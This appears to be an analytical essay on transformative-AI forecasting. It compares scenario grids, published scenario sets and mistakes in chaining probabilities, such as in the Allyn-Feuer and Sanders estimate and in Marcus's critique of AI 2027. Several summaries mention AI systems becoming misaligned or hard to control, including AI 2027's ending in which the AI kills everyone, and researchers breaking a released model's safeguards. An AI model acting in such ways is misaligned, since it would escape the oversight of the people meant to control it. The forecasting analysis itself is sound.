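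People disagree about what a leader could do in three months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. It also gives reasons why very capable AI might not speed up technology much: scientists need time to run experiments, companies have to set up supply chains for specialized materials, and regulation adds delays.

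*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more skeptical that anyone would gain a decisive advantage. One reason it gives is that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A country would also need a very large lead to undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Three months of superior AI might be enough to disable a rival's data centers with a cyberattack, but probably not to build a drone army, unless AI had already transformed factories.

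### How large are the leads now?

Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about a hundred people how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. Roughly 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. The typical answer was about three months, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* on the Hungarian news site Qubit. The audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop AI more safely.

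A show of hands is weak evidence because people can see how others vote. But many in the audience had inside knowledge of the industry, and their answer is at the low end of the three-to-nine-month range in *AI 2027*.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what you measure and which models you count. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models, compared with three months for Kimi. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If cyberattacks are the quickest way to use a lead, the cybersecurity gap is probably the more important one.

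If open-weight models trail the best models by three to seven months, anyone with enough chips could keep running AI close to the best available during a takeoff of several years, as long as developers kept releasing such models. With the same gap and a takeoff of three months, the best open-weight models at the end of the takeoff might still be ones made before it began, which could leave one company with AI that nobody else can match.

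### Software, chip design and chip production favor different builders

A takeoff might need AI to automate only software research, or chip design as well, or even chip production. Forethought argues that each addition makes the takeoff slower and gives more countries some influence over it.

| What drives the takeoff | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Countries most likely to be involved |
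|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI, about three months | 50% | United States |
| Software and chip design | Printing new chips, many months | 75% | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Building factories, years | 90% | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

Forethought calls the percentages very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

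A takeoff based on software alone favors whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, because nobody has time to build more chips. Forethought thinks power could end up with one country, or even one company. If the takeoff also needs better chips, the leader depends on firms such as TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chips. The firms' home countries could then demand something in return.

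A takeoff that needs many more chips also depends on mines, power plants and construction. Forethought thinks this would help countries that are willing and able to expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years, rather than a few months.

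That is long enough for a country to catch up from far behind. Suppose one country has ten times the chip production of another, but its production doubles every two years while the other's doubles every year. The smaller producer catches up in 6.6 years. In a six-month takeoff, it would only go from 10% of the larger producer's output to 12%.

This supports Forethought's view that China's chances improve with a later date, but only if late takeoffs depend on chip production. If AI automated software research in 2045 and could then improve itself quickly without more chips, whoever had the most chips at that moment would probably win. China might still win, but it would have to catch up industrially before the takeoff began.

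The leader could also change partway through. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a fast software takeoff slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and further progress is slower and depends on better chips or more of them. The fast phase would equal almost three years of progress at the recent rate of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. A rival a few months behind would fall far back at first, but would catch up as its own software improved and the leader's progress slowed. After that, the lead would depend more on who could produce the most chips than on who had started first.

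### How the builders change the pace

Rivalry usually speeds up AI development, because a company with a small lead could lose it by slowing down. In Gan's model, a company going at full speed uses half its compute for research on making AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. By Gan's formulas, halving the compute for capability research would lengthen the 18-month takeoff to about 22 months. A company six months ahead of an identical rival could do this and still finish first, but one three months ahead would finish about a month after its rival.

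Governments could face the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would take time and resources away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Officials might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Rivalry could also slow AI down. *Against racing to AGI* expects countries in a race to consider sabotage and military attacks to stop a rival from dominating them. A leading country that lost its largest data center would have fewer chips for research. Cooperation could sometimes speed AI up, since American companies could train larger models sooner if they pooled their chips in a national project.

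Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently, AI companies basically planned to go as fast as they could. He was encouraged when about 1,000 of their employees petitioned for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend what governments should do, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if everyone had gone as fast as possible. If AI takes an enormous amount of compute, only a few groups can build it, which makes such a deal easier. AI may then arrive later partly because those groups can agree to wait. With Byrnes's method, which needs far less compute, tens of thousands of groups would have to agree.

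## How are many possible combinations reduced to a few scenarios?

Ten forecasting questions with three possible answers each make 59,049 combinations, and nobody can plan for that many futures. General morphological analysis is a method for cutting the number down by judging the answers two at a time:

1. List the questions.
2. List the possible answers to each question.
3. Take every pair of answers to different questions and decide whether both could be true.
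4. Discard every combination that contains an impossible pair.

Judging pairs of answers is much less work than judging whole combinations. Each extra three-answer question triples the number of combinations but adds only nine pairs for each existing question. The ten questions have 405 pairs to judge.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, treats judging pairs as a check on the concepts as well as the combinations. If two answers to the same question overlap, nobody can say clearly what either is compatible with. *Definitions for Conditions*, a glossary for a survey about AI futures, has overlapping answers about the date. One is "before 2040" and the next runs from 2035 to 2070, so a forecast of 2037 fits both.

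Some pairs of answers contradict each other by definition, while others conflict with facts, such as how many chips the world can make by 2030. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also allows normative constraints, which exclude combinations that are possible but unwanted. He warns analysts to use them carefully and label them clearly.

### A grid of 81 combinations

The date, takeoff speed, compute requirement and builder make a small grid.

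| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 |
| Takeoff | Under one year | One to five years | Longer |
| Compute | Within the clusters planned for 2030 | Far beyond them | Little, after a new method |
| Builder | A current leader | A state project | A newcomer |

"A current leader" includes any company that has grown to a similar size by the time transformative AI arrives, and "a newcomer" means a small company or research group. A more careful grid would need another answer about compute, for cases where the requirements are only slightly more than the planned clusters can provide.

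Four questions make six pairs of questions, and each of those has nine pairs of answers, so there are 54 pairs to judge. Only three of them look impossible:

- By 2030, with compute far beyond the planned clusters. The chips won't exist in time.
- Compute far beyond the planned clusters, with a newcomer. When a training run that large first becomes affordable, only the richest companies and governments will be able to afford it.
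- After 2040, with compute within the planned clusters. If the clusters of 2030 were enough, someone would almost certainly have succeeded within ten years of building them. The exception is a world where governments halt development.

The three excluded pairs remove 24 combinations and leave 57. Each pair fixes two answers and leaves nine ways to answer the other two questions. That gives 27 combinations, but three are counted twice because they contain two excluded pairs. In those three, AI arrives by 2030, needs far more compute than the planned clusters and comes from a newcomer, with any of the three takeoff speeds.

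That is still far too many to plan for. Each excluded pair removes at most nine combinations, so reducing 81 to five this way would take at least nine pairs. It's hard to find even a fourth pair that is impossible.

None of the three exclusions involves takeoff speed, so a takeoff of any length remains possible whatever the date, the requirement and the builder. The arguments about whether an early arrival means a fast takeoff concern only what is likely, so they can't exclude any combination at this stage.

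Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction between three answers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, found one when it used the same method. Its questions included whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and whether there is an international agreement on AI. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the Centre assumed that the answers to the first two questions could both be yes only if an agreement had changed who develops AI.

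The small grid has a similar case. A newcomer could build transformative AI by 2030 if a new method made it cheap, and one could eventually afford as much compute as the planned clusters have. But a newcomer that needed that much compute by 2030 would have to compete with the largest companies for chips. Excluding this triple as well would reduce the number of combinations only slightly, to 54.

### Votes, relevance and scores

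The people who have applied this method to AI all needed a further step. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that officials made a first set of scenarios in 2023 by choosing five uncertainties and describing two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against each other left 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 update added a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs, which would double the combinations to 64, but it still has five scenarios.

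Voting for a diverse set of scenarios makes sense for testing policies, since five similar futures would test a policy under nearly the same conditions. But an unlikely scenario can then be chosen over a likely one that resembles something already on the list, so the five chosen are not necessarily the five most probable.

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed down the questions as well as the combinations. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, which makes 512 combinations. It wanted the factors to be as independent as possible, so it dropped those that mainly cause or follow from the others. For example, it dropped a very sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre reasoned that this would affect the final scenarios mostly by making misaligned AI more likely.

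The Centre then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, because it doubted that AI would then become a national security priority. This is a judgment about how governments behave, but they might well race to build AI that was only good at cyberattacks.

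The Centre also left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. This is a normative constraint, and the Centre labeled it, as Ritchey recommends. Readers who miss the label could easily conclude that powerful open-weight models always lead to disaster.

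After these cuts the Centre grouped what was left into about ten storylines, and comments from 20 experts helped turn those into five scenarios.

### Kilian's fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, tried the method on a much larger scale in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They listed 14 questions with a total of 47 answers, which give 15,116,544 combinations. The questions covered the date, the takeoff and the builder, as well as matters such as governance and rivalry between countries.

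To reduce the number of combinations, they surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums about AI safety. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each answer was and 42 for how much it would affect security. These are some of the average ratings, out of 100.

| Answer | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| In 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
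| In over 40 years | 43 | 34 |
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| Developed in the US or Europe | 78 | 20 |
| Developed in Asia or the Pacific | 54 | 66 |

The likelihoods are not probabilities. The three dates cover every possibility except that advanced AI never arrives, yet their likelihoods add up to 151.

Kilian and colleagues then looked for answers whose ratings rose and fell together and found two large groups. One contains an early date, a fast takeoff, a compute overhang, an arms race, weak governance and control of AI by a single project. The other contains a date more than 40 years away, international cooperation, strong governance and AI spread among several or many developers.

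The apparent link between early arrival and fast takeoff may only mean that people who worried a lot about one danger also worried about the others, because the correlations use the impact ratings as well as the likelihoods. The first group contains all eleven answers with the highest impact ratings.

To form scenarios, they gave each pair of answers the average of its two scores. A computer program then sorted 1,120 pairs into four clusters with similar scores. The number of clusters was the researchers' choice, and they named the results:

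- Balancing Act. Countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- Accelerating Change. Several groups of countries compete, technology companies grow more powerful than governments, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks. Many limited AIs communicate with each other and together become hard to control, in about the same period.
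- Emergence. AI takes off fast before 2042, in a secret project in Asia during an arms race.

Averaging is the wrong way to score a pair of answers. The probability that both are true can't exceed the probability of the less likely one, and the average is always at least that high. Averaging also ignores whether the two answers are compatible. A fast takeoff scores 44 when paired with a date over 40 years away and 43.5 when paired with a date under 20 years away, although the researchers' own estimates show that a fast takeoff and the distant date are strongly negatively correlated.

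The clusters therefore group answers that got similar ratings, whether or not one answer makes another more likely. This probably explains why Emergence takes place in Asia even though respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to be developed in the United States or Europe. They rated both a fast takeoff and development in Asia as fairly unlikely and high in impact, so the two ended up in the same scenario. The survey is also from 2022, and many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. Its list of questions is still useful to anyone building scenarios, but its four final scenarios are not a good guide to which answers belong together.

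### Five scenarios held together by likely links

A better way to group the 57 combinations is by facts about the world that would each make several answers likely at once. The links between the date, takeoff, compute and builder suggest five scenarios.

| Scenario | Date | Takeoff | Compute | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | By 2030 | Under one year | Within the planned clusters | A current leader |
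| Early but slow | By 2030 | Over one year | Within the planned clusters | A current leader, with several companies close behind |
| Limited by compute | 2031 to 2040 | Over one year | Far beyond the planned clusters | A current leader or a state project, with the US and China close |
| Late and sudden | After 2040 | Under one year | Little, after a new method | A newcomer |
| Deliberate slowdown | After 2030 | Over five years | Within the planned clusters | A state project |

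The **early and fast** scenario follows from AI being easy to improve. Developers reach the first milestone soon, while their compute is still growing quickly, and AI that does research then finds further improvements faster and faster. The takeoff is too short for anyone to build new chip factories, so the winner is a company that already has many chips.

In the **early but slow** scenario, AI automates AI research by 2030, but further improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so progress comes to depend on new chips. The takeoff lasts years, so a lead of a few months matters little, and several companies go through it at nearly the same time. This is close to the future Altman hoped for in 2023, although he expected it for a different reason.

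An early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, but most early arrivals in the AI Futures Project's simulations didn't meet the project's condition for a very fast one. A set of scenarios that left out an early arrival with a slow takeoff would wrongly imply that early arrivals always lead to fast takeoffs.

In the **compute-limited** scenario, scarce compute explains all four answers. If transformative AI needs far more compute than the clusters of 2030 can provide, developers have to wait for chips, power plants and money. Compute is probably growing more slowly by then, which also slows the takeoff. The delay and the slow takeoff both give China more time to catch up in making chips.

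In the **late and sudden** scenario, today's methods never reach transformative AI, however much compute they use, and researchers need many years to find the missing idea. By then the world has far more chips than the new method needs, so AI can go from unimpressive to superhuman within months, and a small group could afford to get there first.

The builder is the least certain part of this story, because a large company's AI systems might find the idea first. The date could also be earlier, as in Byrnes's forecast.

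In the **deliberate slowdown** scenario, a political decision links the answers. AI could have arrived by 2030, but governments agree to delay it and then keep control of the projects that build it. The arrival date is therefore weak evidence of how hard AI was to build, unlike in the other four scenarios. This scenario is also the exception to the third exclusion in the grid, because a long enough delay could push AI past 2040 even though the clusters of 2030 were sufficient to build it. The delay in *AI 2040: Plan A* is almost long enough to do this.

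The five scenarios cover nine of the 57 combinations, plus one that the grid had excluded. Another 31 differ from one of the nine by a single answer, so a planner can treat them as variations. For example, if the American government took over the leading company in 2028 and the rest of the early-and-fast scenario stayed the same, only the builder would change.

The other 17 combinations differ by two answers, and 13 of them involve a new method. So the set is weakest on new methods, where one scenario has to cover every date, takeoff and builder. The most worrying gap is probably the case where a current leader finds a new method in the 2030s and takeoff then lasts less than a year. AI is now doing original work in mathematics and computer science, so this case seems at least as plausible as a newcomer finding the method after 2040. Readers who find it more plausible could make it the main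 version of the fourth scenario.

### What published scenarios vary and what they hold fixed

Most published sets of scenarios start from one question and answer the others based on it. The OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), which fixes the date and varies how capable AI is by then. It describes four paths and illustrates each with the length of software task that AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

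| Path | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues judged all four paths plausible based on evidence up to October 2025. By mid-2026 the best AIs already had time horizons of 12 to 24 hours, so on this measure AI has left the first path. Those time horizons were at most two doublings short of the level that the second path allows for 2030, and recently they have doubled about every four months. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

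Each path also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In one, AI is good at most mental work but can't retain what it learns on the job, and in the other, it can do almost nothing in the physical world.

However, the four paths don't specify their causes. The paper lists several reasons why progress might stall: larger models might stop getting better, investors might lose interest or governments might intervene. These would lead to very different futures after 2030. If investors had lost interest, progress could resume once funding returned, but if larger models had stopped improving, researchers would need a new method. The paths also don't depend on who builds the AI, so they can't show how the builder is linked to the pace of progress.

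The Government Office for Science also looks at 2030, but it combines capability with other uncertainties. Its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI, but in Open Frontier, freely available models are nearly as capable as closed ones, and many companies and countries compete to build the best AI. This creates more economic opportunity and much more misuse. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also match each other in capability, and differ mainly in whether people keep their jobs and whether countries cooperate.

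Only one of the British scenarios, Take-Off, has AI that outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. There, the United States controls the best systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. No scenario in the set combines very fast progress with cooperation between countries, or with a single country far ahead. Officials who used these scenarios might conclude that fast progress always leads to a dangerous race, when it is only likely to.

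*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves and how few developers control it. From slowest to fastest assumed growth in compute, they are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Arms Race (tied), and Takeoff. The compute used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in The Plateau and 3.5 in Takeoff, and growth then slows in all five scenarios. Even the fastest of these rates is below the recent rate for leading language models, which is about a factor of five a year.

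The scenarios then split into different endings. In The Plateau, progress has slowed by 2027, and the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. If the gamble fails, AI stocks crash, and society gets used to cheap, moderately useful AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers break that model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions in a wave of automated cyberattacks. Readers can see how one event changes several answers at once, which is harder to show in a table of combinations.

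The Centre's stories end between 2029 and 2032, so we can learn little from them about how an early arrival would differ from a late one. The Plateau ends without transformative AI. In the grid above, it would count only as a later date, with the takeoff, the compute and the builder still unknown.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote about scenarios for Convergence Analysis, held the date fixed in a different way. She assumed that transformative AI arrives by 2035 and asked how that could happen. Her answer was seven routes:

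- Developers keep adding compute, and that is enough.
- Compute growth hits a bottleneck, but profits from AI pay for a way around it.
- Compute growth hits a bottleneck, and AI that does AI research keeps progress going at about its old pace.
- The same bottleneck occurs, but AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate.
- Compute keeps growing, and AI that does AI research accelerates progress as well.
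- Two further routes depend on a new approach to building AI.

Qureshi argues that having so many routes makes an early arrival more plausible. This is a good argument against the view that a single obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, would rule it out. But the number of routes is not evidence by itself, since anyone can lengthen the list by splitting one route into two. Three of the seven routes also depend on AI that can do much of the work of AI research, so all three fail if that turns out to be very hard.

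Different routes can also produce very different takeoffs with the same arrival date. If adding compute is enough, AI could reach the transformative level in 2034 and keep improving at an ordinary pace. If AI research accelerates, AI could reach that level in the same year, but in the middle of a very fast takeoff. Someone who forecasts "by 2035" therefore also has to say which route they expect.

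*AI 2027* follows a single combination in detail, almost exactly the early-and-fast scenario. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an AI that can replace its programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after the public learns that the company's newest AI may be misaligned. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer superintelligence, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

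Writing out one story month by month exposes problems that a grid can't. Two answers may be compatible in general but conflict on timing, for example if a company needs a data center in June but can't finish it until December. But a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, and readers of *AI 2027* learn almost nothing about what would change if its dates were wrong by ten years.

| Set | What varies | What stays fixed |
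|---|---|---|
| OECD | How capable AI is, and which abilities lag behind | The date, 2030. The builder plays no part |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and cooperation | The date, 2030, and British policy |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress, number of leading developers, relations between the US and China | The period, from 2025 to about 2030 |
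| Qureshi | What drives progress | Arrival by 2035 |
| *AI 2027* | Whether the leading company slows down in late 2027 | The date of the first milestone, the compute and the builder |

None of these sets includes a scenario in which transformative AI first arrives after 2040 and brings rapid change. Kilian's Balancing Act and the latest of Forethought's three dated futures have it arriving that late, but in both the change is fairly gradual. A government that tested its plans against all of these scenarios would not have considered a world where AI disappoints for twenty years, most safety researchers move on to other work, and someone then finds the missing idea.

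## How likely is each scenario?

A forecaster can weight a scenario by answering its questions one at a time, each on the assumption that the earlier answers are true, and then multiplying the results. For three answers:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

These numbers are invented to show the method. Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving early, meaning by 2030. A fast takeoff, lasting less than a year, has a 60% chance if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. One of today's leading companies has a 90% chance of building the AI if it arrives early and 40% if it arrives late, whatever the takeoff speed.

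| Illustrative combination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early, fast, current leader | 50% × 60% × 90% | 27% |
| Early, fast, someone else | 50% × 60% × 10% | 3% |
| Early, slow, current leader | 50% × 40% × 90% | 18% |
| Early, slow, someone else | 50% × 40% × 10% | 2% |
| Late, fast, current leader | 50% × 30% × 40% | 6% |
| Late, fast, someone else | 50% × 30% × 60% | 9% |
| Late, slow, current leader | 50% × 70% × 40% | 14% |
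| Late, slow, someone else | 50% × 70% × 60% | 21% |

Adding up the rows gives an overall chance of 45% for a fast takeoff and 65% for a current leader. Multiplying the three overall probabilities (50% × 45% × 65%) would give about 15% for a fast takeoff led by a current leader, whether it came early or late. The correct figures are 27% for early and 6% for late.

These numbers imply a probability of 27% for the early and fast scenario, 18% for early but slow, and 9% for late and sudden. The compute-limited and deliberate-slowdown scenarios share the 35% for a late arrival with a slow takeoff. To divide it between them, a forecaster would need a fourth question, such as whether governments caused the delay. The remaining 11% falls outside all five scenarios.

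### Asking in a different order

The order of the questions shouldn't change a scenario's probability. A forecaster could start with the builder, which has a 65% chance of being a current leader. If it is, the chance of an early date is 69% (45 out of 65), and the chance of a fast takeoff given both is 60%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27% again.

Forecasters can therefore check their numbers by answering the questions in a different order. Suppose the forecaster starts with who builds the AI but still gives an early date a 50% chance, because that is the number she always gives. She now gets 20% for the scenario instead of 27%. She has forgotten that a current leader is much more likely to win an early race than a late one, so learning who built the AI is evidence about when it was built. This check only finds contradictions, so a forecaster whose numbers agree in every order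 may still be wrong about all of them.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, tried to turn his forecasts into a bet. One reader multiplied two 25% chances, one for AGI by 2027 and one for quick adoption after that, and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. But if the same causes produce early AGI and quick adoption, the chance of both could be as high as 25%. The reader also left out other ways to reach that outcome, such as AGI arriving in 2028 and spreading within a year or two.

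### Ten steps to 0.4%

These two mistakes can change the answer enormously when there are more steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders broke the arrival of transformative AGI into ten events and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. They count AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly every human task at a price that competes with human workers, so a superhuman but expensive AI wouldn't qualify.

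| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
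| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five events alone bring it down to about 1%.

Paul Christiano objected that this made the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right separately. He compared it to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and answering 1 in 32 on the assumption that each of the five has to be above average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another.

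Suppose transformative AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and chips and algorithms will each independently contribute one, two or three, with equal probability. Someone who requires at least two from each gets a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. But three from one and one from the other would also be enough, so the probability of reaching at least four is 67%.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, so they hadn't treated the events as independent. For example, they would have given the expansion of chips and power much less than 46% if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps succeeded. This answers the objection that they ignored correlation, but not Christiano's point about substitutes. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all ten events happen, and transformative AGI may be possible without some of them.

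Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate. Suppose a scenario requires five steps, and AI is equally likely to be easy to improve, which gives each step a 90% chance, or hard to improve, which gives each a 20% chance. Each step taken alone then has a 55% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. But the chance that all five succeed is 30%, because each success is evidence that AI is easy to improve and so raises the chance of the next. The correct probabilities to multiply are 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%.

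Few people would raise their estimates that far. After imagining four successes in a row, a forecaster should conclude that they had been wrong about AI in general, but most would keep their old view and add a few points each time. Estimates that rose from 55% to 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% would multiply to 11%, about a third of the right answer.

The war estimate may be an example. Much of the 30% risk that a war would derail AGI came from Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made today. A critic pointed out that the world would probably depend less on Taiwan if it had massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step assumes. One of the authors agreed that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

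The same critic noticed that the list includes five disasters that could stop AGI but no surprises that could bring it about. AGI might be sped up by an international race, an investment boom, or an expensive superhuman AI that was good enough at science to make itself cheap. If each had a 5% chance of being enough to bring about AGI, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to over 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. The reply was that this would be a very reasonable addition.

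Sanders defended the result by saying that the component estimates were quite uncertain, and that "precisely our uncertainty" made the product so small. But uncertainty about ten questions justifies 99.6% confidence in a conclusion drawn from them only if the uncertainties are mostly independent, and here many of them depend on how good AI gets.

The estimate now looks far too low. Christiano, for example, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third. If it arrived by 2030, it would have 13 years to help design robots, chips and power plants, which would make those steps much more likely to succeed. Those later steps could still fail because factories take time to build. But hardly anyone who shares Christiano's view of the first step could accept probabilities of 60% and 46% for the later ones.

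None of this makes it wrong to multiply conditional probabilities, and people who never multiply can end up far too confident in a long argument. The safest approach is to use few steps, allow each one to fail without ruling out the outcome, and add up the routes:

P(outcome) = P(step) × P(outcome given step) + P(no step) × P(outcome given no step)

### Can a detailed story be likely?

*AI 2027* has faced the opposite criticism, that readers find it plausible because nobody multiplied the probabilities of its steps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls it a "house of improbable longshots". He supposes that the story needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, treats them as independent and gets a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

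He also mentions the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a woman named Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and many people rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding details to a story can make it more believable even though it makes the story less probable.

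That part of the objection is correct, and it applies to every detailed scenario. But Marcus's number is of little use as an estimate. He chose 5% for the sake of argument, and the steps are far from independent, because each AI in the story helps to build the next. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 2.4% chance, about 600 million times his figure.

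Marcus doubted, among other steps, that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By METR's measurements, AI has since sped up AI research at Anthropic considerably. This step may have come late, but a timeline that runs a year behind *AI 2027* is still much closer to that scenario than to the decades-long timeline Marcus thought possible.

Any one detailed story about the future has a tiny probability, including one in which AI progresses slowly until 2050, with named models and dates. A tiny probability for one story therefore isn't evidence for a different kind of future. A forecaster needs the probability of the whole group of stories that share the important features. In the illustrative table, "early, fast, current leader" has a probability of 27%, although any single month-by-month version of it would have a probability near zero.

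Some details can change without affecting that group. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, for example, argues that giving the fictional company OpenBrain a lead of three months or more was very wrong, because the real companies are so close together. If that criticism is right, the race won't happen exactly as the story describes, but superintelligence could still arrive on the same date.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already tested the approach in 2021 with an amateur story about the years up to 2026. The story got many things wrong, so as a whole it was false. But more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

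Marcus's argument that delays add up is stronger. *AI 2027* went through several rounds of writing, and in each one its authors described one period, then the next, until they reached an ending. Choosing the most likely continuation each time can produce a story that moves much faster than the typical outcome. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. A writer who always picks the more likely option gets a two-year story. If the steps are independent, the chance that they take only two years is 13%, and the median is four years.

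*AI 2027* responded to criticism of this kind in a note added in November 2025. The team wrote that they didn't know when AGI would come, and that 2027 had been their most likely year, with medians somewhat later. They had always presented the scenario as "one of many possible futures", but also as their best guess, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Marcus pointed out that only one of three forecasts in an appendix gave superhuman coding even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

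MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, predicted in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people would later think the scenario was too fast. It wished the authors had said so more prominently. It also noted that nobody involved was more than 95% confident in transformative AI within twenty years. A sentence on the first page such as "we think there is about an X% chance that AI progresses at least this fast" could have prevented much of the confusion.

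### Scenarios without probabilities

Some scenario authors deliberately give no probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them to its five scenarios but decided against it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains that the Centre wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and discuss which decisions lead to it, instead of asking which was most likely.

There are good reasons not to assign each scenario a probability. An official who sees "15%" next to a scenario may stop reading, even if the scenario would be a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people tend to plan around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Preparing for an inconvenient future often produces tools that work in easier ones too. And the probability of a scenario such as an arms race depends on what officials do after reading about it, so any single number assumes a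 particular policy.

But anyone who writes a set of scenarios has to judge likelihood. The Centre discarded combinations it found implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability near zero. Readers can see which futures it thought too improbable to include, but not whether it thinks a sudden takeoff is twice as likely as a plateau or a tenth as likely.

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own. Some will treat five scenarios as equally likely, and others will give the most weight to the most vivid one. Officials with a limited budget need at least a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario. Probabilities also let people check afterwards how well the authors forecast.

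Rough ranges would avoid most of these problems, especially if the authors stated the policy they were assuming for each one. "Between 10% and 30% if governments do nothing new, and under 10% if the United States and China reach an agreement" is more useful to an official than a single figure of 15% or no number.

### What published forecasts cover

No published forecast gives a joint probability for any of the five scenarios. Some give the pieces for one or two of the answers.

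| Scenario | Forecasts that bear on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | Lifland on the date and the takeoff, Forethought on the builder | A forecast of all three together |
| Early but slow | The same ones | How many companies would still be close together |
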